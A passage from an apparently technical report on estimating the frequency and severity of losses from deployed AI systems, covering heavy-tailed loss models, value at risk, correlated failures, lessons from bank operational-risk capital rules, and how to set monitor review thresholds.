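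*Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) shows how much one event can affect an estimate of the mean loss. The paper uses data from Advisen, a company that collects reports of cyber losses. For firms in the information sector, there are 668 losses with a median of about $38,000 and a mean of about $12 million. The largest is $5 billion, which is 62% of the total. Without it, the mean would be $4.6 million. That one loss therefore raises the mean by a factor of 2.6, even though the other 667 are a far larger sample than most AI operators can hope for.

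### No upper bound without a cap

In general, an operator cannot add a safe margin to a noisy average without assuming a particular curve. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves this for any family of distributions in which every member has a finite mean, every number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members also belongs to the family. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Catherine Chen, 2023) states the consequence for quantities that cannot be negative, such as losses. Without further restrictions, no finite sample gives a nontrivial upper confidence bound on their mean.

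The proof works by comparing possible worlds. Suppose the operator's 60 losses look like draws from the usual Pareto curve. In a second world, one miss in 1,000 costs $1 billion and the rest follow the same curve. Sixty misses in that world have a 94% chance of including no billion-dollar loss, so the operator would usually see the same kind of data. But the mean cost of a miss is over $1 million instead of $30,000, and the expected annual loss is about $62 million instead of $1.8 million. A bound that is valid in both worlds has to be high even when the data contain no such loss. Replacing the $1 billion with ever larger losses raises the bound without limit, so a procedure that is right 95% of the time in every such world has to give an infinite bound at least 95% of the time.

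Fitting a Pareto curve gets around the theorem only by assuming the second world is impossible. That assumption may be reasonable if large losses arise in the same way as small ones, as when a wrong payment can be for any amount. It is much less reasonable if the worst losses have a different cause, because ordinary losses then provide no information about them.

The theorem also doesn't apply if losses are capped, but the resulting bound is proportional to the cap. If no miss can cost more than $10 million and none of 60 losses came near that, the argument behind the rule of three implies that up to about 4.9% of misses could still cost that much. Allowing for this adds $490,000 to the mean cost of a miss, or $29 million a year. The operator would need about 1,000 losses to reduce the allowance to $30,000 per miss, or about 10,000 if the cap were $100 million.

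### Evidence from cyber losses

Cyber incidents are the closest large body of loss data, and some of the tails fitted to them are very heavy. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) cites work by Eling and others that found tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, which imply an infinite mean. The paper's literature review gives the same range for nuclear accidents, and an index of 1 or less for the worst cost overruns in information technology projects. Estimates for more than 40,000 operational losses at banks, sorted into eight business lines, ran from 0.7 to 1.2. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two significantly so.

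With an α of 0.65, one in 20 of the hypothetical deployment's misses would cost more than $1 million, instead of one in 1,000. About one in 1,800 would cost more than $1 billion, or about one every 30 years at 60 misses a year.

Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), however, in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analysed more than 200,000 records of complaints to the French Gendarmerie and concluded that the expected loss is finite, which they call a necessary condition for insuring the risk. These complaints come from individuals and companies in rural areas and the outskirts of towns, whereas one of the studies that found heavier tails took its 1,579 incidents from a database of operational losses. A household cannot lose a billion dollars, so a lighter tail in the French data is unsurprising, and neither result refutes the other. An operator borrowing a tail index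 would have to decide which source's victims are most like those its own failures would harm.

Even within one database, the estimated tail depends on the method. Advisen lists more than 132,000 events, but fewer than 3% have both a loss figure and the company details that Peters and colleagues needed. Their estimates of the tail index varied greatly with the choice of estimator and with whether they trimmed the largest losses. They argue for trimming because enormous reported losses are often rounded, partly settled or doubtful, and may never become real payments. Depending on the method, the same line of cyber insurance could look affordable or impossibly expensive. But the largest losses also carry the most information about the tail. A doubtful $5 billion claim is worth checking, but dropping it because it is large means assuming how heavy the tail is instead of estimating it.

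### Cutting off the tail

Nobody can lose an infinite amount, which is a good argument for truncating a fitted curve at some physical or financial maximum. Chen and colleagues accept that modellers do this, either with a hard cut-off or by attaching a lighter tail far out, but object that the results then vary greatly with the method. They also note that no data set can prove that a mean is infinite, and that infinite-mean models only fit some data better.

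The table gives the mean cost of a miss when the minimum cost is $10,000 and every loss above the cap counts as equal to the cap.

| Tail index | $1 million cap | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $28,000 | $29,400 | $29,800 | $29,900 | $30,000 |
| 1.1 | $46,900 | $59,900 | $70,200 | $78,400 | $110,000 |
| 0.65 | $125,000 | $302,000 | $699,000 | $1.6 million | infinite |

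At a tail index of 1.5, the operator hardly needs to know the cap to estimate the mean loss. At 0.65, each tenfold increase in the cap more than doubles the mean, so the choice of cap largely determines the result. Both sides of the dispute therefore seem partly right, because the true mean is finite but the operator cannot determine it from the loss records.

The right cap also depends on whose loss the operator is counting. A company with $100 million in assets cannot pay out more than that, so it might cap the loss there, but the people it harms can lose more. If α is 0.65 and the largest possible harm is $10 billion, the average harm per miss is about $3.6 million. An estimate of the company's own loss, made for its shareholders from the same data, would be only a fifth of that.

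### Loss data for AI failures

For AI systems there is hardly any loss data to fit a distribution to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examines the data available to insurers and reports that public incident databases rarely if ever give the exact dollar cost of an incident. Lawsuits add little of the missing data, because many end in private settlements and others take years. Some failures go unnoticed because an agent can keep producing plausible but wrong results. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market, but reporting that insurers lack data does little to promote its business.

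They expect private claims records to grow quickly. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. But the hypothetical operator needs about 400 comparable losses for a usable estimate of the mean, and those are hard to collect. Claims pooled across several years and many products come from different systems, most of which will have been replaced by the time there are enough claims.

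Trout and colleagues also see signs that the tail is getting heavier. In 2022 a typical case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 families were bringing wrongful death suits, and a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results that, according to the report, had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. By the underwriting company's own index, incidents doubled each year over roughly the same period, but usage grew much faster, so incidents per use fell.

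Rising records are weak evidence of a heavier tail, because more incidents would bring larger records even if the tail stayed the same. With an α of 1.5, doubling the number of incidents each year raises the expected record by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The jump from a refund to tens of millions is much bigger than that, but it is based on a handful of cases that made the news. A better reason to expect larger losses is that newer systems can do more. An agent that moves money or changes software can cause kinds of damage that a customer service chatbot could not.

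### Borrowing a distribution

Trout and colleagues suggest filling the gap with the cost of similar incidents that did not involve AI. They argue that the legal exposure is much the same whether a chatbot or an employee reproduces copyrighted text. The same goes for data breaches, bad financial advice and defamation.

This is plausible for the cost of one case, but less so for the number of cases one fault can cause. An adviser who misunderstands a tax rule harms their own clients, whereas a model with the same misunderstanding gives the wrong answer to everyone who asks. The report makes a similar point when it explains that AI differs from older insured risks because nobody updates all employees' minds at the same moment. So an operator could use human cases to estimate the cost per victim, but would need its own estimate of how many people a fault reaches before someone notices.

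Perrier proposes starting from the loss distribution for a comparable process without AI and refitting it as data come in. After each refit, a goodness-of-fit test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov checks whether the borrowed shape still fits. The test measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed shares of losses below any given value. It works fairly well for the bulk of the distribution. If the operator borrowed an α of 1.5 and the true value was 1.1, the largest gap would be 11 percentage points, and the test would have a reasonable chance of detecting the difference after about 150 losses.

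The test would not detect a rare catastrophe. Suppose the borrowed curve is right for 99% of misses, and the other 1% come from a separate tail with a mean of $3 million. This tail roughly doubles the mean cost of a miss. But the borrowed curve and the true one can never differ by more than one percentage point, and the test's critical value falls to that level only after about 18,500 losses, which would take about 300 years. Tests that put more weight on the tail would do better, and so would investigating every large loss. Until such losses occur, though, their size and probability are a matter of judgement, as Perrier acknowledges.

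### Asking experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is an example of careful use of judgement. It comes mainly from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The aim is to estimate how much these four factors change when attackers have an AI system that can solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

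Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors in one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The group then discussed the results, and everyone estimated again. A simulation draws all the factors from one expert at a time, so the final distribution keeps the disagreement between experts.

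The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as damage. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because probabilities, unlike quantities, cannot exceed 1. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so it was largest for the most capable systems. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Language models acting as experts gave probabilities within 6% of the humans' on average, but quantities up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right, at least for the damage terms.

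An operator who copied the method would also have to watch the shape of the curve. For quantities, the models use a PERT distribution, which has a lower bound a, a most likely value m and an upper bound b. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6

The bounds come from fitting the curve to the expert's answers. Because the curve has an upper bound, b, its mean is always finite, whatever the real losses are like. When b is much larger than the other two values, the mean is about a sixth of b, so it depends mostly on the value experts are least able to judge. With a and m both at $10,000, raising b from $1 million to $10 million raises the mean from $175,000 to $1.7 million.

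The PERT curve also expresses an expert's uncertainty about a quantity, such as the damage from an attack, rather than how much losses vary from one attack to the next. If the operator used the curve with the $1 million bound as its severity distribution, it would overstate ordinary losses and leave out extreme ones. Half of all misses would cost more than $138,000, compared with $16,000 under the Pareto curve, and none would cost more than $1 million.

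It might be better to ask experts about the tail directly. For a Pareto curve, the share of losses above $100,000 that also exceed $1 million is 10^(−α). An answer of 1 in 32 implies an α of 1.5, 1 in 20 implies an α of 1.3 and a mean of $43,000, and 1 in 10 implies an infinite mean. Few people could defend 1 in 20 against 1 in 10, so a sensible operator would treat such answers as a range of scenarios. Still, expert judgement can sometimes be accurate even with few data. Trout and colleagues recall that early nuclear insurers put serious accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the time said one in 20,000. The insurers were estimating frequency, however, and a comparable success for severity is harder to find.

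### The worst reachable harm

The last substitute is red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail as badly as possible to find out how much damage it could do. Trout and colleagues propose using the results to set an upper bound on severity, much as a crash test shows what happens to a car in a collision. They argue that if a system does not leak customer data or make unauthorised payments even under sustained attack, its tail is meaningfully shorter.

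Red teaming gives a lower limit on the worst possible harm. If red teamers get the hypothetical assistant to send a $200,000 payment, the operator knows that a loss of at least $200,000 is possible. If they fail to get a $2 million payment, the operator knows only that these people could not do it in the time they had. Red teaming also doesn't show how likely a loss is, so the operator can't use it to estimate α.

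Limits outside the model are a firmer basis for a cap on losses. If the payment system rejects any transfer above $10,000, engineers can check that rule by conventional means, and it holds however the assistant behaves. The limit has to apply to the whole incident, since a single fault that sends 1,000 permitted transfers can cost $10 million. Red teamers can look for ways around the rule, such as splitting a payment or using another account.

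Such limits work much better for actions than for words. The search feature in the Minnesota case could only produce text, not move money, and the damage came from what customers did after reading that text. No technical setting caps the loss from an assistant that gives advice, and a contract that limits liability protects the operator without reducing the harm.

Where a cap on losses is possible, it can improve the estimate more than years of loss data. If the hypothetical operator could cap the cost of each miss at $1 million, the mean cost would be $28,000 with a tail index of 1.5 and $125,000 with the 0.65 from the cyber studies. The expected annual loss would then be between $1.7 million and $7.5 million. This is about the same range as 50 recorded losses gave, but the operator could calculate it before the first loss occurred.

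## Combining frequency and severity into a total loss

The simplest total is the expected loss, which needs only a frequency and an average cost. Srivastava and Sah calculate it for a hypothetical lender whose AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month. They assume that 3% of decisions involve a technical failure and that a harmful failure costs $50,000 on average. With almost no human oversight, 85% of failures do harm, and the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275 per decision. If people review every approval above $10,000, only 15% of failures do harm, and the expected loss falls to $225. These inputs are illustrative, but if they were right, reviewers costing $100,000 a month would prevent more than $1 million a month in expected losses.

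The lender still would not know how large its losses could be in a bad month. At $225 per decision, it expects to lose $225,000 a month. If every incident costs exactly $50,000, it would average four or five incidents a month, and fewer than one month in 1,000 would have more than 12, or $600,000 in losses. But the same average could come from one $50 million loss every 18 and a half years and no other losses. A lender with $10 million in reserve could absorb the smaller, regular losses indefinitely, but a $50 million loss would eventually bankrupt it.

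Srivastava notes that the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses from each exposure, even if their failures are related. The rest of the total loss distribution is harder to estimate because it depends on how the failures are related.

### Simulating a year

Actuaries use a compound model for this. The total loss in a year is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

where N is the number of missed failures and each X is the cost of one of them. In the standard version, the costs are independent draws from a single distribution, and the count does not depend on them. Böcker and Klüppelberg, in *Operational VaR*, trace the approach to insurance work by Filip Lundberg in 1903.

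The total rarely has a distribution that anyone can write down, so analysts usually simulate it. Dutta and Perry (2006), in *A Tale of Tails*, a study of losses at American financial institutions, follow four steps:

1. Draw the year's count N from a Poisson distribution with mean λ.
2. Draw N costs from the severity distribution.
3. Add them up to get the year's total.
4. Repeat for one million simulated years.

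A Poisson distribution describes events that happen independently at a steady rate. In the hypothetical deployment λ is 60, and about 95% of years would have between 45 and 75 misses. To draw a Pareto cost, the operator takes a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates $10,000 × U^(−1/α). When α is 1.5, a U of 0.5 gives about $16,000 and a U of 0.001 gives $1 million.

The operator then sorts the million totals. Their average should be close to the expected loss of $1.8 million, and their median should be about $1.6 million. The thousandth largest is the 99.9% VaR, and the average of the thousand largest is the expected shortfall.

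A short simulation is too noisy to estimate the 99.9% VaR. Only about ten of 10,000 simulated years exceed it, so chance alone would move the estimate by about 20%. With a million years, this falls to about 2%. Extra simulated years take little computing time, but they reduce only this noise and do not correct an error in the operator's α.

### The single-loss approximation

When costs are heavy-tailed, a short formula gives nearly the same VaR and shows which inputs matter. The derivation starts with the largest of n costs. It exceeds x unless every one of them stays at or below x, so for large x

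P(largest cost > x) = 1 − (1 − P(X > x))^n ≈ n × P(X > x)

The Pareto and the lognormal belong to a class of distributions called subexponential. For these, the chance that the sum exceeds x approaches the chance that the largest cost alone exceeds x, as x grows. Averaging over the random count replaces n with λ:

P(S > x) ≈ λ × P(X > x)

VaR at level q is the x at which this chance equals 1 − q, so

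VaR of the year's total ≈ the severity quantile at 1 − (1 − q)/λ

and for Pareto costs this is x_min × (λ/(1 − q))^(1/α).

With 60 misses a year, a loss that occurs once in 1,000 years corresponds to one miss in 60,000. The operator therefore needs the 99.998% quantile of the cost of a single miss. At an α of 1.5, this is $10,000 × 60,000^(2/3), or about $15 million, more than eight times the expected annual loss. At an α of 1.1, it is $221 million. The Pareto multiples from earlier give an expected shortfall of about $46 million at an α of 1.5 and $2.4 billion at an α of 1.1.

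Böcker and Klüppelberg compared the formula with simulations of Pareto losses at the same two tail indices and found that it was more accurate at 1.1. Larsen (2015), in *Operational Risk Models and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Error for Small Sample-Sizes*, ran a similar check on curves fitted to bank losses. For a Pareto tail with an index of 1.11, the formula gave €213 million and simulating a million years gave €217 million. For a Weibull curve, which has a lighter tail, the formula's result was 30% too low.

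One reason for the gap is that the formula ignores the cost of the year's other misses. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) correct for this in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* by adding λ times the mean cost, which is the expected annual loss. This raises the hypothetical operator's figure from $15.3 million to $17.1 million. In their tests on two lognormal loss distributions, the corrected formula was within 1.3% of the simulated VaR for the heavier tail but up to 12.5% too low for the lighter one.

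The formula fails if the operator caps each loss. With the $1 million cap from the last section, the 99.998% quantile equals the cap, so the formula gives $1 million, which is less than the expected annual loss of $1.7 million. Adding the mean does not fix this, because about one year in 580 would have two or more misses that reach the cap. An operator with a cap should simulate the total loss instead.

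### Which input matters most

The number of requests, the base rate and the miss rate affect the formula only through λ, and VaR grows with λ^(1/α). Doubling the miss rate therefore doubles the expected loss but multiplies VaR by only 1.6 when α is 1.5. The table uses the formula without the correction for the mean.

| Change to the hypothetical deployment | Expected annual loss | 99.9% VaR |
|---|---|---|
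| None (60 misses, α = 1.5) | $1.8 million | $15 million |
| Miss rate doubled to 10% | $3.6 million | $24 million |
| Every cost doubled | $3.6 million | $31 million |
| Base rate ten times as high | $18 million | $71 million |
| α = 1.92 | $1.3 million | $3 million |
| α = 1.2 | $3.6 million | $96 million |
| α = 1.1 | $6.6 million | $221 million |
| α = 1.08 | $8.1 million | $266 million |

Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.2 raises VaR more than a tenfold increase in the base rate does. The 95% interval for α from 50 recorded losses runs from about 1.08 to 1.92. Across that interval, the expected loss changes by a factor of about six and VaR by a factor of 86. An operator who can improve only one estimate should improve the estimate of α if the decision depends on the worst years. For the expected loss, the miss rate and base rate may matter just as much, since tests and audits can easily leave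 either uncertain by a factor of ten.

The same scaling applies to longer periods. Risk managers often multiply a one-year VaR by the square root of the number of years, a rule that comes from the normal distribution. Over ten years, this would give $48 million for the hypothetical deployment. Böcker and Klüppelberg's rule multiplies by 10^(1/α) instead, which gives $71 million.

Heavy-tailed losses also make oversight less protective in the credit example than the drop in expected loss suggests. If the lender's losses are Pareto with an α of 1.5 and the same $50,000 mean, human review still cuts the expected loss by 82%, but it cuts the monthly 99.9% VaR by only 69%, from $14.4 million to $4.5 million.

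The operator would need a very long record to estimate VaR well. If the costs are exactly Pareto and the operator estimates α from k losses, the relative standard error of VaR is roughly

ln(λ/(1 − q)) / (α√k)

as long as it is small. Bringing it down to 10% takes about 5,400 losses, or 90 years of them, compared with about 400 losses for the mean.

Larsen measured this error by drawing 40,000 samples from a known curve and estimating VaR from each. With 100 losses per sample and a true tail index of 1.11, the middle 90% of estimates ran from 70% below the true VaR to 269% above it. With 1,000 losses, they still ran from 33% below to 49% above. The average estimate from 100 losses was 36% too high, although the median was 2% too low. The average was too high because a small error in α towards a heavier tail raises VaR far more than an equal error towards a lighter tail lowers it.

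In those tests, Larsen always drew his samples from the type of curve he then fitted, but a real operator also has to choose the type. Larsen fitted five types to one set of losses from a consortium of banks that share such data, and the formula gave VaRs from €10 million for the Weibull to €411 million for the log-logistic. Those two would be easy to rule out, because the Weibull was visibly too light for the largest losses and the log-logistic fitted the smaller ones poorly. The lognormal fitted well throughout and gave €47 million, but a generalized beta curve with four parameters looked best across Larsen's four data sets and gave €152 million here.

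A simulation can include the uncertainty about α by drawing a new value for each simulated year. Suppose the operator considers 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9 equally likely. The 99.9% VaR is then about $83 million, compared with $15 million using 1.5 alone. Nearly all of the worst years have an α of 1.1, so an operator who has not ruled out a very heavy tail has to plan largely as though the tail were that heavy.

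### Failures that come together

The Poisson distribution assumes that one miss does not make another more likely. This is doubtful for an AI system because every copy runs the same model, with the same faults. An update can introduce a weakness that affects thousands of conversations within hours, and the monitor may miss it in all of them. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, describes a similar problem for AI subscriptions, where the provider's losses are computing costs. If a model gets worse and needs more text to finish a task, costs rise for many users at once. Gomes also reports that the variance of usage counts is 3 to 20 times their mean, whereas the two are equal in a Poisson distribution.

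Harmful actions can cluster too. Suppose an operator runs 1,200 copies of an agent, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of joining an attack. If the copies acted independently, the chance of two or more joining would be about 1 in 14,000. But if the same input can trigger the same fault in every copy, hundreds could join at once.

The effect of clustering on the total depends on what the misses in a cluster have in common. They may share only their timing, so some years have many more misses than others but each miss has its own cost. Analysts often model such counts with a negative binomial distribution, which is a Poisson distribution whose mean varies at random. Böcker and Klüppelberg show that this kind of clustering does not affect VaR in the limit as q approaches 1, because the formula uses only the average count.

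However, the 99.9% level can be far from that limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an update disables the monitor, which then misses all 1,200 harmful requests instead of 60. The average number missed rises only to 71 a year, and the formula gives a VaR of $17 million. But the expected loss in a year with a disabled monitor is $36 million, and about a third of such years would cost more than that. Losses above $36 million would therefore occur about once in 300 years, so the true 99.9% VaR must be higher than $36 million. The operator can estimate it correctly with a simulation that randomly decides at the start of each year whether the monitor works.

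A shared fault can also make the costs similar, as when one bug sends the same wrong payment to ten customers. Each cluster then acts like a single loss ten times as large. If the 60 misses arrive as six clusters of ten, the expected annual loss is still $1.8 million, but the 99.9% VaR rises from $15 million to $33 million, and clusters of 100 raise it to $71 million. Clusters of size c multiply the VaR by c^(1 − 1/α). At an α of 1.1, clusters of ten would raise it by only 23%, because one very large miss already accounts for most of the loss in the worst years.

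Safeguards can also share faults. Suppose the operator has a monitor that misses 5% of harmful requests and adds a second that misses 20%. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1% of harmful requests, leaving 12 misses a year and a VaR of about $5 million. But Srivastava would assume independence only if a test showed it, and otherwise uses a bound. The chance that both monitors miss a request can be as high as the smaller of their two miss rates, here 5%. At that bound, the second monitor catches nothing that the first one missed, and the VaR stays at $15 million.

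### When pooling does not help

Insurance relies on the average of many independent losses being more predictable than a single loss. This stops being true when the tails are heavy enough. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compares three distributions. For normal losses, the spread of the average of n losses shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For Cauchy losses, which have a tail index of 1, the average has the same distribution as a single loss. For Lévy losses, which have a tail index of 0.5, the spread of the average grows in proportion to n.

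The single-loss approximation explains why. The average of n losses exceeds x when their total exceeds n times x, and the usual cause is one loss above that amount. For Pareto losses,

P(average > x) ≈ n × P(X > nx) = n^(1−α) × P(X > x)

Pooling among n members divides each loss by n but exposes every member to all n members' disasters. This lowers each member's risk when the tail index α is above 1, because the division outweighs the extra exposure, and raises it when α is below 1.

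Suppose two companies each face one loss of at least $10,000 and agree to split the total evenly. If α is 1.5, sharing lowers each company's chance of paying more than $1 million from 0.1% to about 0.07%. If α is 0.65, as some studies of cyber losses suggest, sharing raises that chance from 5% to about 6.5%. With 100 companies sharing losses at the same α, each company's chance would be more than 22%.

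Chen and colleagues build on a theorem that extends this result beyond the far tail. For independent Pareto losses with an α of 1 or less, sharing raises the chance of exceeding any given threshold above the minimum loss. They also prove a version for a random number of losses, as in the compound model. The result therefore holds at whatever VaR level a company chooses.

If losses are capped, the mean is finite, and a large enough pool would bring each member's share close to that mean. However, Chen and colleagues show that a similar penalty for pooling remains if the cap is high enough, so the pool may have to be very large before its members benefit. The members' losses would also need to be independent, and they may not be if the companies rely on the same AI model, even if the tail is light.

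If the hypothetical operator's service grows and the number of misses doubles, VaR rises by a factor of 1.6 when α is 1.5, so the risk per request falls. When α is 0.65, VaR rises by a factor of 2.9 and the risk per request increases.

### What banks learned

Banks have tried this method on a large scale. Basel II, an international agreement on bank regulation, required them to hold capital against operational risk, which covers losses from external events and from failed processes, people and systems. Its Advanced Measurement Approach let banks calculate the amount with their own models, most of which were compound models. The capital had to match the 99.9% VaR of one year's losses.

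Dutta and Perry tested how well this worked at seven institutions, each with at least 1,000 recorded losses. Different severity curves gave vastly different capital figures for the same institution. Some curves passed statistical tests of fit but still led to figures above 100% of the institution's assets. Dutta and Perry also fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the losses above a threshold. For more than half of the institutions, the fitted tail had an infinite mean and the capital figure was implausibly large, whichever threshold they used. The single-loss formula gave almost the same results as the simulation, so the implausible figures came from the fitted tails.

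They preferred the flexible g-and-h distribution, which gave consistent figures for all seven institutions, with a median of 0.79% of assets. But they counted a figure as reasonable only if it was below 3% of assets, though they say a 10% limit would have led to much the same conclusions. A rule like this catches absurd results but cannot show that the true risk is small, because it would also reject a model that had correctly found a large one.

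In March 2016 the Basel Committee, the supervisors behind the agreement, proposed replacing the internal models with a single formula. According to Peters and colleagues, banks' modelling practices varied so widely that their capital figures were hard to compare. *The AMA method* (Buczak, 2026) dates the withdrawal of the Advanced Measurement Approach to 2024.

Buczak argues that the differences between banks resulted from a flaw in the method itself. A 99.9% VaR for the year depends on quantiles of a single loss at 99.99%, 99.999% or higher, which no bank had enough data to estimate reliably. The required quantile also depends on how many trivial losses a bank records. If the hypothetical operator began logging nine negligible failures for every costly one, λ would rise from 60 to 600 and the required quantile from 99.998% to 99.9998%, although the risk had not changed.

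A correct severity distribution would cancel this out, since the extra failures also make large losses a smaller share of all failures, but a single curve fitted to all the failures might not. Larsen's version of the formula avoids the problem by fitting the tail only to losses above a threshold and counting only those losses in λ. The operator still has to choose the threshold and has fewer losses to fit.

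Peters and colleagues wanted regulators to keep internal models and standardise how banks build them. They objected that the proposed formula was unstable too. The formula combines a measure of a bank's business volume with its average losses over ten years, and gives extra weight to losses above €10 million and €100 million. In their simulations, a bank's required capital could more than double from one year to the next while its business and true risk stayed the same.

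The formula was also developed from an earlier compound model that the Basel Committee had fitted to only five years of data from each bank. When Peters and colleagues tested that fitting procedure on simulated losses with a true VaR of €459 million, the average estimate ranged from €470 million to €38 trillion, depending on the fitting rule and the range of values searched. A simple formula can therefore still depend on the fragile estimates of the compound model it replaces.

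These results do not show that internal models would have been steadier. In Larsen's tests with 100 losses, even an analyst who knew the right type of curve could easily estimate VaR at a third of the true value or at more than three times the true value.

Internal models respond faster than the formula when controls improve, and Peters and colleagues criticise the formula for responding too little to risk. If the hypothetical operator halved its miss rate, a compound model's 99.9% VaR would fall by 37% immediately, while a ten-year average of its losses would fall by only about 5% in the first year.

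## Using the loss distribution to decide on deployment

Lowering the score at which a monitor flags a request catches more harmful requests but also sends reviewers more harmless ones, so the operator needs to know how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one harmful request.

### When to flag a request

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it costs c for the review, whatever the reviewer finds. Letting it through costs p × L on average, where L is the average cost of a miss. If reviewers always recognise harm in time to stop it, the operator should flag the request when

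p × L > c, or p > c/L

If a review costs $5 and a missed harmful request costs $30,000 on average, the operator flags any request with more than a 1-in-6,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests that a well-set monitor flags near this threshold will therefore be harmless. If a false alarm also drives away some customers, the operator adds that cost to c.

The rule requires real probabilities, but a monitor's score is often only a ranking. When it is, the operator can compare two settings by counting the harmful requests each one misses and the false alarms it raises. For example, a stricter setting might miss 2 harmful requests a month instead of 5 but raise 50,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

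| | Current setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a month | 5 | 2 |
| False alarms a month | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Monthly cost at α = 1.5 | $200,000 | $310,000 |
| Monthly cost at α = 1.1 | $600,000 | $470,000 |

The stricter setting costs $200,000 more in reviews and prevents three misses, or about $67,000 per miss prevented. It saves money overall if the average miss costs more than that, which is true for Pareto-distributed costs when α is below about 1.18. Fifty recorded losses gave a 95% interval for α of 1.08 to 1.92, so the operator could have years of data and still not know which setting is cheaper. An intermediate setting might be cheaper than both, because the extra flags closest to the old threshold probably catch more harm than the rest.

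The operator can depend less on α by using a different L for each request. A request that can move at most $500 is worth reviewing only if its chance of being harmful is above 1 in 100, while for one that could move $1 million the threshold is 1 in 200,000.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

The value of catching a failure also depends on what happens after the alarm. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for simulated robot arms that pick up and place objects. When a monitor raised an alarm, the operator would stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. Losses are measured in resets, and the time for a typical successful attempt counts as a tenth of a reset.

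In one condition, about 137 of every 1,000 attempts failed. A monitor that watched for lack of progress caught 88% of these failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Stopping them early saved about 11 resets' worth of time in total. Each false alarm wasted about 1.24 resets' worth by ending an attempt that would have succeeded. The time saved could therefore offset only about nine false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, a break-even rate of 1.01%. The actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had tuned the monitor for 5% on separate data. Acting on its alarms took the equivalent of 0.08 more resets per completed task than ignoring them.

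Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have been worth using only if its false-alarm rate was below about 3%. Standard measures of accuracy and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could not establish in any of 15 comparisons that acting on the alarms led to lower losses than never intervening. Replacing the reset with a scripted recovery movement reduced the excess loss by a factor of between 3 and 13, which was still not enough to show a benefit in the main conditions.

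These results come from a simulator with assumed costs, and every failure was a timeout, so a miss only wasted time. The same calculation gives a very different answer for the hypothetical assistant, whose monitor prevents 95 misses a month. Preventing them saves $2.85 million, enough to pay for 570,000 reviews. The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore 5.7% of traffic, while the actual rate is 0.1%. If half of the reviews came too late to stop the harm, the break-even rate would fall by half.

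### Four decision rules

So far the operator has compared average costs. It could instead limit value at risk (the annual loss exceeded in only 0.1% of years), expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst 0.1% of years), or the worst-case loss. The table shows the figure each rule would use, with and without a $1 million cap on the cost of each miss. The figures exclude review costs, and the tail figures are approximate.

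| | α = 1.5 | α = 0.65 | α = 1.5, capped | α = 0.65, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $1.8 million | infinite | $1.7 million | $7.5 million |
| 99.9% VaR | $15 million | $224 billion | $3.9 million | $15 million |
| 99.9% expected shortfall | $46 million | infinite | $4.2 million | $16 million |
| Largest possible single loss | no limit | no limit | $1 million | $1 million |

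Minimising expected loss suits an operator that can survive any single loss and will run many deployments. At an α of 1.5, such an operator would keep the current monitor. An operator that had to keep its VaR below $10 million would choose the stricter monitor, which lowers VaR from $15 million to about $8 million but costs $1.3 million a year more on average. If the operator would otherwise hold the extra $7 million in reserve at a cost of 10% a year, the stricter monitor would save it $700,000 a year, which is less than the monitor's added cost.

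A company can easily satisfy a VaR limit without becoming safer. Suppose a product has a 0.08% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss and otherwise loses nothing, so its 99.9% VaR is zero. If the company launches two such products and they fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.16% and their combined VaR is $1 billion. A company that checked each product separately would approve both. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 0.1% of years, avoids this problem because it is already $800 million for one product, since the disaster occurs in 80% of those years.

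When the mean is infinite, the expected-loss rule cannot rank the options, because the current monitor, the stricter monitor and a service that handles one request a year all have an infinite expected loss. All three also fail any limit on expected shortfall, which is infinite too. VaR stays finite and, at an α of 0.65, is about four times lower for the stricter monitor than for the current one. However, an operator could bring VaR down to zero by making misses rarer than one in 1,000 years, and the expected loss would still be infinite. A rule that requires a cap on the worst-case loss works at any α, but it rules out every deployment where nobody can enforce the cap.

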